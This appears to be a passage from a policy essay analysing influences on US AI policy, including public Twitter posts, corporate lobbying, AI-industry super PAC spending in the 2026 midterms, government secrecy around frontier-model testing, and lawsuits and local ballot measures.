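Politicians could also hear from people who never file a comment. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag for AI, 1,477 posts on AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify which ones discussed innovation, ethics or competition between countries. He then tested whether posts from Congress rose along with public posts.

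In a week when public posts rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. Posts about innovation showed a similar link. The increase was 13 percent for posts about ethics, which could have been chance, and under 4 percent for posts about competition.

The share of Congress's posts on AI that discussed competition grew from almost none to about a quarter. Schiff suggests that members may have followed experts on military and geopolitical questions. This fits the history of the idea of an AI race, which Pentagon officials and think tanks were the first to promote.

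But the evidence on competition is thin. Members of Congress posted fewer than one message a week about it, so only a very large effect would have shown up. People who post about AI under a hashtag also differ from the general public, and Schiff warns that outside events may have influenced both groups at once. His data end three years before ChatGPT, when most voters had little reason to think about AI.

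### What lobbying bought

Companies spent more on lobbying as the prospect of regulation grew. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first three months of 2026. In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

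These lobbying sums are a poor guide to who got their way. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) found that Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. But Anthropic was in disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department that quarter, while Nvidia already had permission to sell H200 chips to China. Jensen Huang's personal access to Trump probably mattered more than either company's lobbying budget.

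### What campaign money bought

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the industry's donations to super PACs and allied groups at more than $180 million.

Leading the Future, the best-known network, wants light rules and one national standard. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its mission statement opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (quoted in Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. *The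 AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

Gage reports that super PACs supporting regulation outspent its opponents on the 2026 races, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Another tracker put the combined total somewhat higher, at $79 million.

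The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier models and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a candidate without changing the position that the district's next representative would take.

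In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill from lawmakers who would have won anyway. The strategy may still work, since election results don't measure goodwill. The network's largest bet in a competitive general election race was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

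The Democrats Public First backed generally won, and its Republicans mostly lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills, won a House seat with the network's support. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that campaign against the industry's power, targeted 11 candidates in the general election, and all 11 lost. Gage warns against giving the two groups much credit, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

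In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Both can be true, since a voter can name AI as a major factor and still choose the party she always supports. Hashim expects lawmakers to fear the industry's money less from now on, which would be a larger effect than the spending had on any single race.

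### The case for a small circle

Some evidence has to stay secret, such as the encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. An official who has read classified reports may also know better than a well-informed outsider, as Eisenhower did during the missile gap debate. But secrecy kept the public from correcting its mistake about Soviet missiles.

The 1972 law lets officials close only the part of a meeting that deals with classified information, so the national security commission could have protected its secrets and opened the rest of its meetings from the start. Officials have not limited secrecy in this way for frontier models. They use classified tests to decide which models the June 2026 order covers, and the government never published the letter that took Anthropic's models offline.

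Expertise is another argument for limiting who shapes AI policy. In 2023 Schmidt argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave the job to the large companies (Fortune, 2023). He was right that people who have never trained a frontier model can misjudge what a rule would do, but the people who know most about these models usually hold shares in the companies that build them. The better answer is for governments to hire testers, as Britain and the Commerce Department did, and to publish advisers' investments.

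The security framing also brought in people whom officials had long ignored. The guests at a December 2023 Senate forum on catastrophic risk included Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been warning about superintelligence for two decades. Worries about biological weapons and cyberattacks gave such researchers a subject that security officials already understood. Under Trump, they kept some of this access through government testing, while researchers who study discrimination lost theirs. This is the best support for the securitization prediction, although ChatGPT's success and Open Philanthropy's grants would have given them some access anyway.

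### States, courts and the press

People who could not get a hearing in Washington looked for one elsewhere, as the coalition framework predicts. Bores and Wiener went through their state legislatures. Families of teenagers who had died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character.AI. Authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries sued too, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion. Artists and writers had got nothing from the Action Plan two months earlier. The authors' success was limited because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

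Opponents of data centers went to local voters, who sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Employees of AI companies who thought their managers were moving too fast signed open letters and talked to reporters.

Child-safety groups fared better in Washington. Marsha Blackburn told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce a national AI bill with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", and that large technology companies contacted her every day to object. Her allies wanted the White House to create a working group on technology and the family and a council that would include religious Americans. These requests had nothing to do with China, but Trump accommodated some of them even though he talked constantly about the race. This supports the coalition framework, since conservative families are part of the coalition that elected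 him.

A court can compensate people for harm that has already happened, and a town can refuse a building. A state can require a company to publish its safety procedures, but Congress can override that law. None of these routes gives outsiders access to the classified tests or lets them question the officials who decide which models the public may use.
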